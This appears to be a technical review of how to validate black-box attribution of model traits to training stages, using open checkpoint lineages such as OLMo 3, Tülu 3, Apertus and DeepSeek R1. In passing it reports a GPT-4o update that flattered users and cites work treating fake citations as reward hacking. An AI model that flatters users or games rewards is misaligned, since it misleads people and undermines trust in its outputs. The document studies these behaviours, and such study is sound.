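# Validating black-box training attribution against open-weight models with released intermediate checkpoints

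## Inferring training causes from a model's outputs

Black-box training attribution tries to work out, from a language model's replies alone, which part of its training caused a particular behavior. People often do this informally. For example, when a new version of a chatbot agrees with mistaken users more readily than the old one did, commentators might attribute the change to reinforcement learning. Outsiders usually can't check whether they are right, because developers of closed models rarely publish the training data or earlier copies of the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model).

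A few open releases make it possible to test this method, because their developers publish a saved copy of the model from each stage of training. A researcher can use those copies to find the stage at which a behavior appeared, then check whether someone who sees only the model's outputs reaches the same answer. If that person is reliably right, their claims about closed models deserve consideration, even though those claims can't be checked this way.

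### Why outputs alone do not settle it

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. This kind of access is usually called black-box access. An observer sees the output for a given input, but not the weights, the activations (the model's internal numerical states) or the training data. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) distinguishes it from gray-box access, in which the provider also returns more information, such as the probability of an output.

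An update to such a system usually changes several things at once, and a single release may include fresher data, new example answers and a new reward signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that combined several changes, each of which may have contributed to the model flattering users. Comparing outputs from before and after an update therefore measures only the combined effect of its changes.

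The comparison also lacks a baseline. Post-training is the set of later training stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. To show that it raised some rate, a researcher needs to measure that rate in the base model, which companies do not normally offer. Naboulsi (2026) points out in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* that the closed models on sale have already been post-trained, so nobody can separate the effect of post-training from the effect of which model is being tested. An open base model from another developer is a poor substitute because it probably also differs from the closed model in size, data and architecture, any of which could account for a gap. The previous version of the same product is no better, since it has been post-trained too, and the company may have built its successor on a different base without saying so.

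Some of a chat product's outputs are not caused by training at all, because the product combines the language model with other components, such as a hidden system prompt (standing instructions that the provider places before the user's message), filters, web search, and memory of past conversations. An outsider cannot tell the model's contribution from that of the other components, which Michaelov and colleagues call the credit assignment problem. They also describe a versioning problem, in which one product name refers to different systems in different weeks. A snapshot, which is a fixed, dated version served through an API, helps with the versioning problem until the provider retires it.

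They conclude that stable versions would let researchers describe how a closed product behaves, but not explain why. They allow that explaining a closed model from its behavior is possible in principle, provided someone first deals with versioning, credit assignment and the limited information in text-only output.

### The stages of training

Attributing a model's output to a training stage requires a list of the stages. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) describes training as a sequence of phases, each starting from the previous phase's final weights.

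Pretraining comes first, and trains a model to imitate text by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous and varied corpus. Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more specialized mixture, often with mathematics, code and material laid out as instructions and answers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of mid-training for a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. A third stage, which completes the base model, uses another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size, to extend the length of text it can handle.

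The term "base" can be misleading, because an Olmo 3 base model has already been trained on assistant-style text before post-training begins. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and thinking traces (written-out reasoning) in mid-training to prepare the model for later stages. If the base model shows a trait, the source could be pretraining or mid-training, and a researcher would need a checkpoint from before mid-training to tell which.

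Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses to prompts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and trains the model to make the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to learn from preferences without reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own responses and receives a reward only for those that pass a check, such as having the correct final answer to a mathematics problem or code that passes its tests. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) applied SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order to existing base models and released a checkpoint after each stage.

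Not every developer follows this recipe. Reinforcement learning can take its reward from a reward model, a second network that scores responses, instead of from a check. In RL-Zero, the developer applies reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with no SFT first. Attributing a behavior to reinforcement learning is therefore vague. For example, a reward for correct arithmetic and a reward for pleasing human raters could push a model's readiness to agree with users in different directions.

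### Traits, probes and lineages

Testing a claim about a model's character requires a trait, which is a behavioral tendency that a researcher can measure as a rate or score over many prompts. "Sycophantic" is too loose a description, but a researcher could measure the share of 500 conversations in which the model drops a correct answer because the user objected. A probe measures a trait from outputs alone, using a fixed set of prompts and a scoring rule. The prompts and scoring rule have to stay the same across models, or a difference between two readings could come from the probe.

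A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training, and a lineage is a set of checkpoints that descend from one base model through known parent-child relations. Lineages can branch, so measuring the effect of a training stage requires knowing which checkpoint it started from. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) covers 13 seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 checkpoints, including a Think branch that writes out its reasoning before answering and an Instruct branch that replies directly. Olmo 3's developers started the Instruct branch's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) from the Think branch's SFT checkpoint rather than from the base model. Subtracting the base model's rate of a behavior from the Instruct SFT checkpoint's rate would therefore attribute the combined effect of both SFT stages to Instruct SFT alone.

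The subtraction has to run from a checkpoint to its direct child. That difference in the trait's measured rate is the stage effect. Writing r for the rate and E for a stage effect, a model that went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in turn satisfies

r(final) = r(base) + E(SFT) + E(DPO) + E(RLVR)

An outsider with a closed model can measure the left-hand side. All four terms on the right are out of reach, and any number of combinations add up to the same total. Take two imaginary models and the rate at which each agrees with a user who is wrong:

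| | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 10% | 35% | 38% | 40% |
| Second model | 10% | 12% | 15% | 40% |

The probe measures the trait at a rate of 40% in both finished models, but SFT produced most of it in the first and RLVR produced most of it in the second. The rate alone therefore cannot identify the cause, though other features of the outputs might, such as the wording or length of the replies or which prompts trigger the trait. A person might also guess correctly by relying partly on background knowledge about what each kind of training tends to do. For example, someone who always blames reinforcement learning would be right about the second model without looking at it.

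### Three questions that often run together

Attributing a behavior change to training involves three questions: whether the behavior changed, at which stage it changed, and what in that stage caused the change. Each needs different evidence, but a confident answer to the first is often mistaken for an answer to all three.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) illustrates the difference between detecting a habit in a model's outputs and identifying its cause in training. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Anyone with enough replies could have established this by counting words, but OpenAI needed its own records to investigate the cause. It compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs from the same tasks that did not. One reward signal, meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality,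 tended to score the outputs with creatures higher. OpenAI then searched the SFT data for a later model, GPT-5.5, and found many examples containing the same words. An outsider who attributed GPT-5.5's goblins to SFT might have been right about that model and still have missed where the habit began.

A stage attribution claims that a named training stage introduced, amplified or suppressed a trait. The claim applies to one lineage, and the same stage might have had a different effect from a different starting point. For example, DPO might amplify a trait only because of the SFT that came before it. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) object to relying on any single sequence because each stage begins from the previous stage's checkpoint, which mixes inherited effects with new ones. They therefore trained the same base models along five different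 paths.

Finding the cause within a training stage is harder still, because developers choose many parts of a stage together. Between an SFT checkpoint and the DPO checkpoint trained from it, the training objective changes, but the prompts, the source of the responses, the learning rate and the amount of training may change too. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) therefore treats its comparisons of public checkpoints as observational and draws no conclusion from them about any single objective.

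Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) raise a related point in *Position* about tracing behavior to individual training examples. The answer depends on what one holds fixed, because what would happen if someone reshuffled the data and retrained is a different question from what shaped one particular finished model. The same distinction applies to training stages. Subtracting one checkpoint's rate from another's describes the run that took place, but finding out what an ingredient of that run does requires retraining with the ingredient changed.

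### Localization and blind recovery

Stage localization means finding the training stage where a trait changed when the researcher knows the label of every checkpoint. The researcher runs the probe on each checkpoint and subtracts the parent's score from the child's to find where the change occurred. Many studies have done this. In blind recovery, a guesser tries to identify the same stage from outputs without knowing which checkpoint or stage produced them. Very few studies have tested whether this works, although outsiders attempt a version of it whenever they explain a closed model's behavior by its training.

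In localization, researchers use labelled checkpoints to establish stage attributions, then score the blind guesses against them. Success at localization is not evidence that blind recovery works, because a researcher who already knows which model is the DPO checkpoint only needs to notice that a number jumped.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) closely parallels this design. The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could query a prediction model but had no access to its weights, and the researchers had planted flaws for it to find. They gave it a single tool for running calculations and queries, made flawed and clean models reply in the same form so that the format would not reveal which were flawed, and recorded every call to catch attempts to look inside the tool. A blind test of training attribution needs the same precautions, but its answer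 key will be less certain. Researchers know a planted flaw exactly because they put it there, whereas they have to measure the origin of a naturally occurring trait. That measurement has sampling error, and two training stages may have effects too close to rank.

In related black-box work, *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, 2025) tests whether one model derives from another by looking for a correlation between the suspect model's behavior and the order of the other model's training examples. A positive result identifies an ancestor but not the later stage that gave the descendant a particular trait.

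Validating black-box attribution then takes the following steps. The order matters because someone who writes the answer key after reading the guesses can adjust it to match them.

1. Choose a lineage with a released checkpoint for every stage and a clear record of which checkpoint came from which. Where the record is partial, limit the claims to the stages it covers.
2. Write probes that every checkpoint can answer, including the base model, which may continue a prompt instead of replying to it.
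3. Run the probes on the labelled checkpoints, compute each stage effect with its margin of error, and fix the resulting attributions as the answer key.
4. Retrain from the same parent checkpoint with one ingredient changed, to test what in the stage produced the effect.
5. Strip the labels, hand the outputs to guessers who have not seen the key, and collect from each a named stage and a degree of confidence.
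6. Score the guesses against the key, and compare the result with chance and with a guesser who names the same stage every time.
7. Only then turn to a closed model, and keep to traits and training recipes that resemble the ones in the test. An open checkpoint on a researcher's own machine runs without hidden instructions or filters, so the closed product will be the harder case.

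## Choosing a fully documented lineage such as OLMo or Tülu

An answer key can cover only the training stages for which the developer released a checkpoint, and it depends on an accurate record of which checkpoint each model was trained from. Few developers provide both the checkpoints and the record. Researchers often use the OLMo and Tülu models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The Swiss Apertus 1.5 models are a useful addition because their developers applied the training stages in a different order.

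### What a usable release contains

A usable lineage includes released weights for the base model and for the end of every post-training stage. With only the base and final models, a researcher can subtract one from the other but can't separate the effects of individual stages. Some popular models don't allow even that subtraction, such as Qwen 3 32B, which Ettinger and colleagues note has no released base model.

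The developer also has to document each checkpoint's parent, because repository names suggest an order but don't establish it. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, documents the ancestry of the seven lineages it covers. One is SmolLM2, a small open model whose SFT release lists a version with an 8k-token context window as its parent. The study instead uses the published 1.7-billion-parameter endpoint as the base model. The difference between the SFT model's score and that base's score could therefore reflect differences between the two bases as well as the effect of SFT.

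When the training data for each stage is public, a researcher can search it for a trait, as OpenAI did with its goblins, or use it to run the stage again. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) repeats Ai2's SFT and DPO for OLMo 2 1B under several random seeds, using the published set of 378,301 preference pairs.

Checkpoints saved partway through a stage are also useful, though not essential. They show whether a trait rose steadily or jumped, and how much it drifts between neighboring checkpoints while the training recipe stays the same. If the trait changes no more than that over a whole stage, the change is weak evidence that the stage affected it.

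Finally, the release needs a documented chat template, the pattern of markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply. If two checkpoints receive the same question in different formats, the format may explain the difference between their answers. In a related mistake, described in *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) left the last post-training stage out of their 70-billion-parameter model because it seemed to damage the model's mathematics. After the release, they traced the damage to the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), whose settings differed between that stage and the previous one. With the settings fixed, most capabilities barely changed, so anyone comparing scores before the fix would have wrongly blamed the training method.

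### Four releases compared

In the table, B stands for billions of parameters and each arrow runs from one stage to the next.

| Release | Base model | Post-training order | Public data | Sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Llama 3.1, from Meta | SFT → DPO → RLVR | Post-training only | Include 8B and 70B |
| OLMo 2 | OLMo 2 base | SFT → DPO → RLVR | Every stage | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B |
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 | Olmo 3 base | Think: SFT → DPO → RLVR. Instruct: Think SFT → Instruct SFT → DPO → RLVR. RL-Zero: RLVR only | Every stage | 7B, 32B (RL-Zero: 7B only) |
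| Apertus 1.5 | Apertus 1.0 after further pretraining | 8B: SFT → RLVR → DPO → SDPO. 70B: SFT → RLVR → DPO | Every stage | 8B, 70B |

Tülu 3 is a good choice for measuring SFT, DPO and RLVR, but outsiders can't trace a trait that its base model, Llama 3.1, already has, because Meta has not published that model's training data. Naboulsi used Tülu 3 at 8B and 70B and OLMo 2 at 13B, with four checkpoints for each (base, SFT, DPO and final).

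OLMo 2 has the widest range of sizes, but its stages aren't identical across them. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of whether assistants reply in the user's own variety of a language, lists an extra 1B checkpoint, RLVR1, between DPO and the final Instruct model. Subtracting the DPO score from the final score at 1B therefore skips RLVR1.

Apertus 1.5 has a separate repository for each post-training stage, though users must accept a use policy before downloading. Two of its stage names cover more than one training run. The first SFT run used sequences of up to 16,384 tokens, after which the 8B model's score on a test of finding information in very long inputs fell from 54.8 to 8.3. The developers added a second SFT run on long sequences to repair this. A trait could likewise fall and recover within a single named stage. At 70B, "DPO" also covers two runs, the first on a fixed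 set of response pairs and the second on pairs built from the model's own fresh responses.

Only the 8B model went through self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a short final training stage. A judge model compares a reply with the Apertus charter, a published statement of principles, and writes feedback. Training then shifts the model toward the replies it would favor if it could see that feedback. A difference between the finished 8B and 70B models may therefore have nothing to do with size.

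The newest alternative is Instella-MoE, a model trained on AMD hardware. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces checkpoints for pretraining, mid-training, long-context extension, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, along with the data mixtures and code. Its reinforcement learning had two parts, so a researcher would need to check which part the released checkpoint follows. Ai2 announced no new Olmo generation between September and November 2026, though it released new training software, Olmo-core 3. Ai2's *Newsletter archive* records an earlier model, Olmo Hybrid, from March 2026. A researcher considering Olmo Hybrid would first need to confirm that it has a checkpoint for every post-training stage.

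### The three branches of Olmo 3

Olmo 3 has the richest structure of the four releases because three branches start from one base model. The Think branch's SFT data contains about 2.3 million examples, many with responses from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, which are other developers' reasoning models. In its DPO pairs, Qwen 3 32B generated the chosen responses and the much weaker Qwen 3 0.6B generated the rejected ones. Reinforcement learning then used about 105,000 prompts covering mathematics, code, instruction following and chat.

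The Instruct branch has its own SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning data, with the reasoning traces removed and examples of tool use added. The RL-Zero branch consists of several 7B models, each trained on mathematics, code, instruction following, general chat or a mixture of these.

Instruct SFT starts from the Think SFT checkpoint, so the difference between it and the base model reflects two training runs, each on more than two million examples. Attributing the whole difference to Instruct SFT can even reverse the sign of its effect. For example, a model might agree with mistaken users in 10% of conversations before either run, 30% after Think SFT and 18% after Instruct SFT. Subtracting the base rate makes Instruct SFT appear to raise the rate by 8 points, when it lowered it by 12.

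This mistake is easy to make because the names suggest that Instruct SFT starts from the base. *Answering in the User's Variety* lists the Olmo 3 7B checkpoints with an arrow straight from the base to Instruct SFT. *Coopshift* uses one base, one SFT and one later checkpoint from each lineage, and its SFT checkpoint for Olmo 3 is also the Instruct one. Both papers put the checkpoints in the right order, but a change between the first two is the combined effect of the two SFT runs.

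Reading the model's replies would not reveal the missing ancestor, Think SFT. Ettinger and colleagues found that the Instruct SFT checkpoints gave short answers with no trace of the earlier reasoning format. But in a test on an intermediate 7B model, starting from Think SFT raised the average benchmark score from 44.5 to 47.8. An answer key for this branch should list Think SFT as a separate entry or, failing that, attribute the change to "the two SFT runs" and count either as a correct guess.

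### What each comparison isolates

Subtracting a direct parent's score from its child's gives the effect of everything the developer did in between, including choosing which result to keep. For Olmo 3 Think, Ai2 tried several learning rates for SFT, asked the best candidates informal test questions, and averaged the weights of two of them. If the staff preferred a warmer or blunter candidate, the measured SFT effect includes that preference.

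How developers set up a training stage can also hide the method's usual effect. Preference data often favors longer responses, so Ai2 limited the length difference between chosen and rejected responses in the chat portion of the Instruct DPO data. A small DPO effect on wordiness in this branch would be weak evidence of how DPO affects wordiness elsewhere.

Olmo 3's RLVR stage used automatic checks for mathematics, code and instruction following, but a language model graded the chat responses. By the published prompt counts, chat made up about 20% of the Think mixture and 29% of the Instruct mixture. If a model becomes more flattering during this stage, the language model's grades could be the cause, and a key that lists only "RLVR" would hide that possibility.

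Comparing Olmo 3 Think 32B with Olmo 3.1 Think 32B isolates the length of reinforcement learning better than any other pair in the release. Ai2 stopped the first at 750 steps, then continued the same run on the same data to 2,300 steps to produce the second. On Ai2's safety tests, the parent DPO checkpoint scored 65.3, the 750-step model 68.8, and the 2,300-step model 83.6. Someone with only the earlier model would have concluded that reinforcement learning barely affected safety. The longer run also lowered the score from 74.2 to 69.1 on AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge model compares chat responses. This pair is suited to studying traits that might build up slowly, such as evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it.

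The meaning of the version number varies within the Olmo 3 family. Comparing Olmo 3 with Olmo 3.1 measures the effect of extra reinforcement learning only in the Think branch. Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B is the 32B model in the Instruct branch, and its base model is named Olmo 3.

Comparing an RL-Zero model with its base model involves neither SFT nor DPO. If a trait rises, neither stage was necessary for the rise. If it doesn't, reinforcement learning might still produce the trait in a model that has been through SFT. The base model's mid-training data included instructions and reasoning traces, so this comparison does not show what reinforcement learning does to a model trained on raw text alone.

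The RL-Zero models are also siblings that share a parent but differ in their prompts and rewards, so comparing the mathematics model with the instruction-following model can suggest which kind of reward matters. Comparing RL-Zero with the finished Think model is much less informative, because Ai2 trained RL-Zero with simpler prompt formats, a shorter response limit and a different set of mathematics problems, any of which could explain a difference between the models.

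### Separating a method from its position

Tülu 3, OLMo 2, the main Olmo 3 branches and Instella-MoE all run SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order. Because RLVR always comes last, a trait that rises during that stage might reflect either the method or more training on a model that has already been through SFT and DPO. Adding lineages with the same order doesn't distinguish these explanations. Naboulsi numbers the checkpoints from 0 to 3 in all three model families in the study, and a rise between 2 and 3 fits both.

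The effect of a training stage depends on the checkpoint it starts from. For example, the change DPO makes to an SFT checkpoint can differ from the change it makes after both SFT and RLVR. A lineage with one fixed stage order can be used to measure only one of these effects.

Xu and colleagues measured both on the 8B Apertus model, using online DPO, the version that builds its pairs from the model's own fresh responses. On IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions such as a word limit, they got

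E(DPO | SFT) = 86.1 − 80.2 = 5.9 points

E(DPO | SFT, RLVR) = 89.6 − 85.8 = 3.8 points

On a multi-turn, multilingual version of the test, the corresponding gains were 7.4 and 1.5 points. The method was nearly the same in both positions, except that it sampled eight responses per prompt in the first and twelve in the second. The most likely explanation is that RLVR had already taught the model much of what DPO would have. The Apertus list of stage repositories has no checkpoint with DPO applied directly to the SFT model, so outsiders would have to retrain one to repeat the comparison on a new trait.

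Ettinger and colleagues ran a similar test in the other direction, applying reinforcement learning to both the SFT and the DPO checkpoint of Olmo 3 Think 7B. IFEval scores rose by 4.9 points when training started from the SFT checkpoint and by 6.4 when it started from the DPO checkpoint. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the score fell by 3.1 points from the SFT checkpoint and rose by 1.6 from the DPO checkpoint. The opposite GPQA results could be noise, since the scores after reinforcement learning come from a single evaluation run and GPQA was the most variable test in the suite.

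Without retraining anything, a researcher can still compare Apertus with a lineage trained in the usual order. In Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, DPO came right after SFT and raised the AlpacaEval score by 21.5 points, and the reinforcement learning that followed lowered it by 2.4. In the 8B Apertus model, reinforcement learning came right after SFT and raised the score by only 0.6 points, and DPO then raised it by 12.1. The large gain came with DPO in both orders, which suggests that the method matters more than its position for this trait.

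That evidence is only partial, because the two families also differ in base model, data and type of DPO. They aren't fully independent either, since Apertus's developers took their DPO prompts from the Olmo 3 Instruct set, though they replaced the responses.

A difference caused by the type of DPO can be mistaken for an effect of order. DPO raised IFEval by 3.8 points in Apertus 8B but by only 0.3 in Olmo 3 Instruct 7B. Ai2's use of fixed pairs may explain this gap just as well as the different sequence does. When Xu and colleagues applied DPO with a fixed set of pairs to their SFT checkpoint, IFEval did not improve (80.2 before, 80.0 after).

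The effects of SFT are harder to separate from the effects of coming first, because SFT is the first post-training stage in all these lineages except RL-Zero, which omits it. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) examined how well models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. In two models with a checkpoint for each stage, those judgments changed during SFT. Swapping the later stages cannot show whether SFT itself caused the change or any first round of post-training would have done the same. RL-Zero allows a limited check, because its post-training starts with reinforcement learning.

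An answer key should record "DPO, applied after SFT in Olmo 3 Instruct 7B" rather than just "DPO". Including Apertus in the blind test also helps expose a guesser who assumes reinforcement learning always comes last.

### Checking parentage before measuring anything

Model repositories can change after release. For example, Ettinger and colleagues report using an updated checkpoint of K2-V2, another open model, that its developers uploaded in January 2026. Researchers can specify which version they used by giving its revision hash, a string of characters that identifies one exact state of a repository. Naboulsi fixed every open checkpoint to such a hash, and *Answering in the User's Variety* does the same for files downloaded in September and October 2026. Researchers still need the developer's documents to establish which earlier model a checkpoint was trained from, because a hash only identifies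 the files.

The following checks cover both:

1. Write down each checkpoint's parent, using the technical report and the model card (the description page published with the weights). *Coopshift* settled on the right base for another model, InternLM2, from the card of its SFT release.
2. If the documents disagree or leave a gap, go back to the last ancestor they agree on and attribute the change to the whole interval.
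3. Look for extra runs within each named stage, such as a long-context run, a second round of reinforcement learning or an average of several checkpoints.
4. Where the developer tried several candidates, confirm that the released checkpoint is the one the next stage started from. Ai2 ran the Instruct branch's reinforcement learning from two different DPO candidates before choosing a winner.
5. Repeat these checks for every model size.
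6. Record the full revision hash of each repository instead of relying on "main", the default label for its latest version. Keep a local copy of the weights, tokenizer and chat template.
7. Compare the tokenizer and template files of each parent and child, and note any difference.
8. Reproduce one published benchmark score for each checkpoint. A large mismatch may mean the wrong file, the wrong template or a thinking mode left on. The last is a particular risk with Apertus 1.5, where one set of weights serves both modes and a setting in the template switches between them.

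## Using partial records from DeepSeek and Qwen

DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team publish the weights of many strong models, but not a checkpoint for every stage of training. Researchers can still use these releases to confirm some stage attributions if they know which stages separate one published model from another. There is also a dispute about whether DeepSeek's models learned to reflect on their own answers through reinforcement learning. It depended on a measurement of the base model that the first accounts did not include.

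### How DeepSeek's models descend from V3-Base

DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and its relatives all start from V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the training that followed:

1. DeepSeek turned V3-Base into V3, an ordinary assistant, with SFT and then reinforcement learning.
2. It turned V3-Base into R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, rewarding correct answers and the use of a required format.
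3. It trained V3-Base on thousands of long, conversational reasoning examples, a stage called cold-start SFT. This produced an intermediate model, Dev1.
4. It applied reinforcement learning to Dev1, which produced Dev2.
5. It went back to V3-Base and trained it on about 800,000 examples, which produced Dev3.
6. It applied a final round of reinforcement learning to Dev3, which produced R1.

Guo and colleagues spell out the restart in step 5 only in an appendix on training settings, so it is easy to miss. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a study of R1's reasoning, describes the same restart. Because of this restart, R1's weights descend from V3-Base and Dev3, not from R1-Zero, Dev1 or Dev2.

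R1 does inherit from those models through its training data. DeepSeek sampled solutions from R1-Zero, kept those that were correct and readable, and had human annotators and V3 rewrite them in a more natural style. These became cold-start examples for Dev1. Dev2, trained from Dev1, generated most of the roughly 600,000 reasoning examples used to train Dev3. A behavior of R1-Zero could therefore reach R1 by imitation, if two rounds of filtering did not remove it.

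Subtracting R1-Zero's rate of a trait from R1's does not give the effect of any one stage. In the notation used earlier:

r(R1-Zero) = r(V3-Base) + E(RL-Zero)

r(R1) = r(V3-Base) + E(second SFT) + E(final RL)

r(R1) − r(R1-Zero) = E(second SFT) + E(final RL) − E(RL-Zero)

A difference of zero could mean that none of the three stages affected the trait, or that RL-Zero raised it by 30 points in one model and the second SFT raised it by 30 points in the other.

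V3 is not a clean comparison for R1 either. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), an internal R1 model generated V3's SFT examples for mathematics, code and logic puzzles. R1's developers later reused part of V3's SFT data for tasks such as writing and translation. A trait found in both V3 and R1 could therefore come from V3-Base or from the data the two projects shared.

### What DeepSeek measured on Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3

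Guo and colleagues report benchmark scores for all three intermediate models. In the table, AIME is a mathematics competition and Aider-Polyglot tests code editing.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |

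In only two pairs of neighboring columns was the second model trained directly from the first. These are Dev1 and Dev2, and Dev3 and R1, and both steps used reinforcement learning. The first round raised AIME by 15.0 points and AlpacaEval by 5.7, while the final round raised AIME by 1.7 and AlpacaEval by 25.5. The first round used only questions that a rule could check. The final round added reward models trained on preferences, which probably explains much of the gain in chat quality, though the two rounds also started from different models.

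Treating the other columns as a sequence gives wrong stage effects. For example, IFEval rises by 25.1 points from R1-Zero to Dev1, which Guo and colleagues cite as an improvement in instruction following. But Dev1 was trained from V3-Base, which scored 58.6, so cold-start SFT added 13.1 points. R1-Zero had lost the other 12.0 during its own reinforcement learning. The second SFT added 19.5 points to V3-Base, though subtracting Dev2's score gives only 6.1. These figures assume that DeepSeek tested the base model in a comparable way.

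Nobody outside DeepSeek can extend the table to a new trait without the weights of Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. DeepSeek's list of released models includes R1, R1-Zero and six smaller models trained on R1's data, but not these three. The training data is also missing. Guo and colleagues announce a public release of SFT and RL data, but their paper has a placeholder instead of a web address, and Marjanović and colleagues describe the data as unavailable.

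Some traits therefore have a documented origin that outsiders can't measure. R1 often writes "I" while reasoning, whereas R1-Zero usually uses "we" or no pronoun. DeepSeek deliberately wrote its cold-start examples in the first person, so cold-start SFT is the likely source of R1's first-person style. But R1's weights don't descend from the model that went through that stage, so the style must have reached R1 some other way, most likely through the second SFT.

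### The dispute over the "aha moment"

In this literature, self-reflection means that a model interrupts its own solution to question or recheck it. Guo and colleagues describe it as emerging during R1-Zero's training. In their best-known example, an intermediate version of the model stops partway through an algebra problem and writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

The DeepSeek-R1 paper reports that the count of ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake", "but" and "check", rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000.

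That evidence comes from a single training run, so it avoids the problem of comparing models with different parents. But at step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and responses became much longer. Some of the late surge in "wait" may be due to the higher limit.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested R1-Zero's base model, V3-Base, which earlier critics of the "aha moment" had not done. They sampled eight responses to each of 500 mathematics questions, using R1-Zero's prompt format. They counted a question as showing self-reflection if at least one of its responses did, according to both a keyword search and a judge model. V3-Base's responses already showed self-reflection on a fair number of the questions, and some contained "Aha" or "wait". Self-reflection was more frequent in R1-Zero's responses.

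Those results are consistent if reinforcement learning amplified self-reflection rather than introducing it, though the size of the effect is less clear. Liu and colleagues found that correct responses averaged 621 characters in V3-Base and 4,965 in R1-Zero, an eightfold increase. If DeepSeek counted reflective words per response, longer responses alone might produce a five- to sevenfold rise. A rate per thousand tokens would help separate more frequent reflection from longer responses.

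The length increase might itself be partly a side effect of the training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to a question and gives response i an advantage based on how its reward compares with the group's:

A(i) = (reward(i) − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Liu and colleagues point out that the usual version also divides by the response's length. Suppose two wrong responses both have an advantage of −1, and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. Each token of the longer response receives a tenth of the penalty that each token of the shorter one receives, so training discourages long wrong responses less. When they trained a small Qwen model without dividing by length or by the standard deviation, its wrong responses became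 much shorter. The division by length may not have affected R1-Zero, because the formula that Guo and colleagues print does not include it.

### The word and the behavior have different histories

Researchers disagree partly because they use different probes. Liu and colleagues left "wait" out of their keyword list because it produced too many false positives. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) used a broader list, and "wait" accounted for about 97% of the reflections it detected in R1's outputs. Probes that differ this much could easily point to different training stages.

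*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait" through 120 models. Eighteen training runs applied reinforcement learning directly to a Qwen2.5, Mistral or Qwen3 base model that almost never produced the word. Accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the 18 runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 occurrences per thousand tokens. In contrast, 13 of 14 models fine-tuned on reasoning traces picked up the word, even though their bases also lacked it.

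Olmo 3's fuller record shows when the model began using "wait" often. Kou and colleagues found the word about 0.04 times per thousand tokens after pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, so mid-training introduced it. Olmo 3's mathematics RL-Zero run then raised the rate from about 5 to 12.7. A different version of GRPO applied to the same base did not multiply the rate, so the amplification depended on the recipe. DeepSeek's release has no equivalent checkpoint from partway through pretraining, so nobody can use this method to determine when V3-Base picked up the word.

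In the one exception among the 18 runs, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, but after reinforcement learning it wrote the word about 0.29 times per thousand tokens. Kou and colleagues suspect that pretraining had left a latent tendency that their sampling barely detected. A rate near zero in the base is therefore weak evidence that the next stage created the trait.

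A model can also learn to check its work without using the word "wait". In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to ten base models and had GPT-4o label the reasoning behaviors in their responses. In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0% of responses to about 50%. Kou and colleagues tested the same trained model and found almost no "wait" in its outputs, which instead contained phrases such as "let's try another possibility". Reinforcement learning may well have introduced the behavior in this model, though Kou and colleagues also found that automated judges can show the opposite trend from human labelers.

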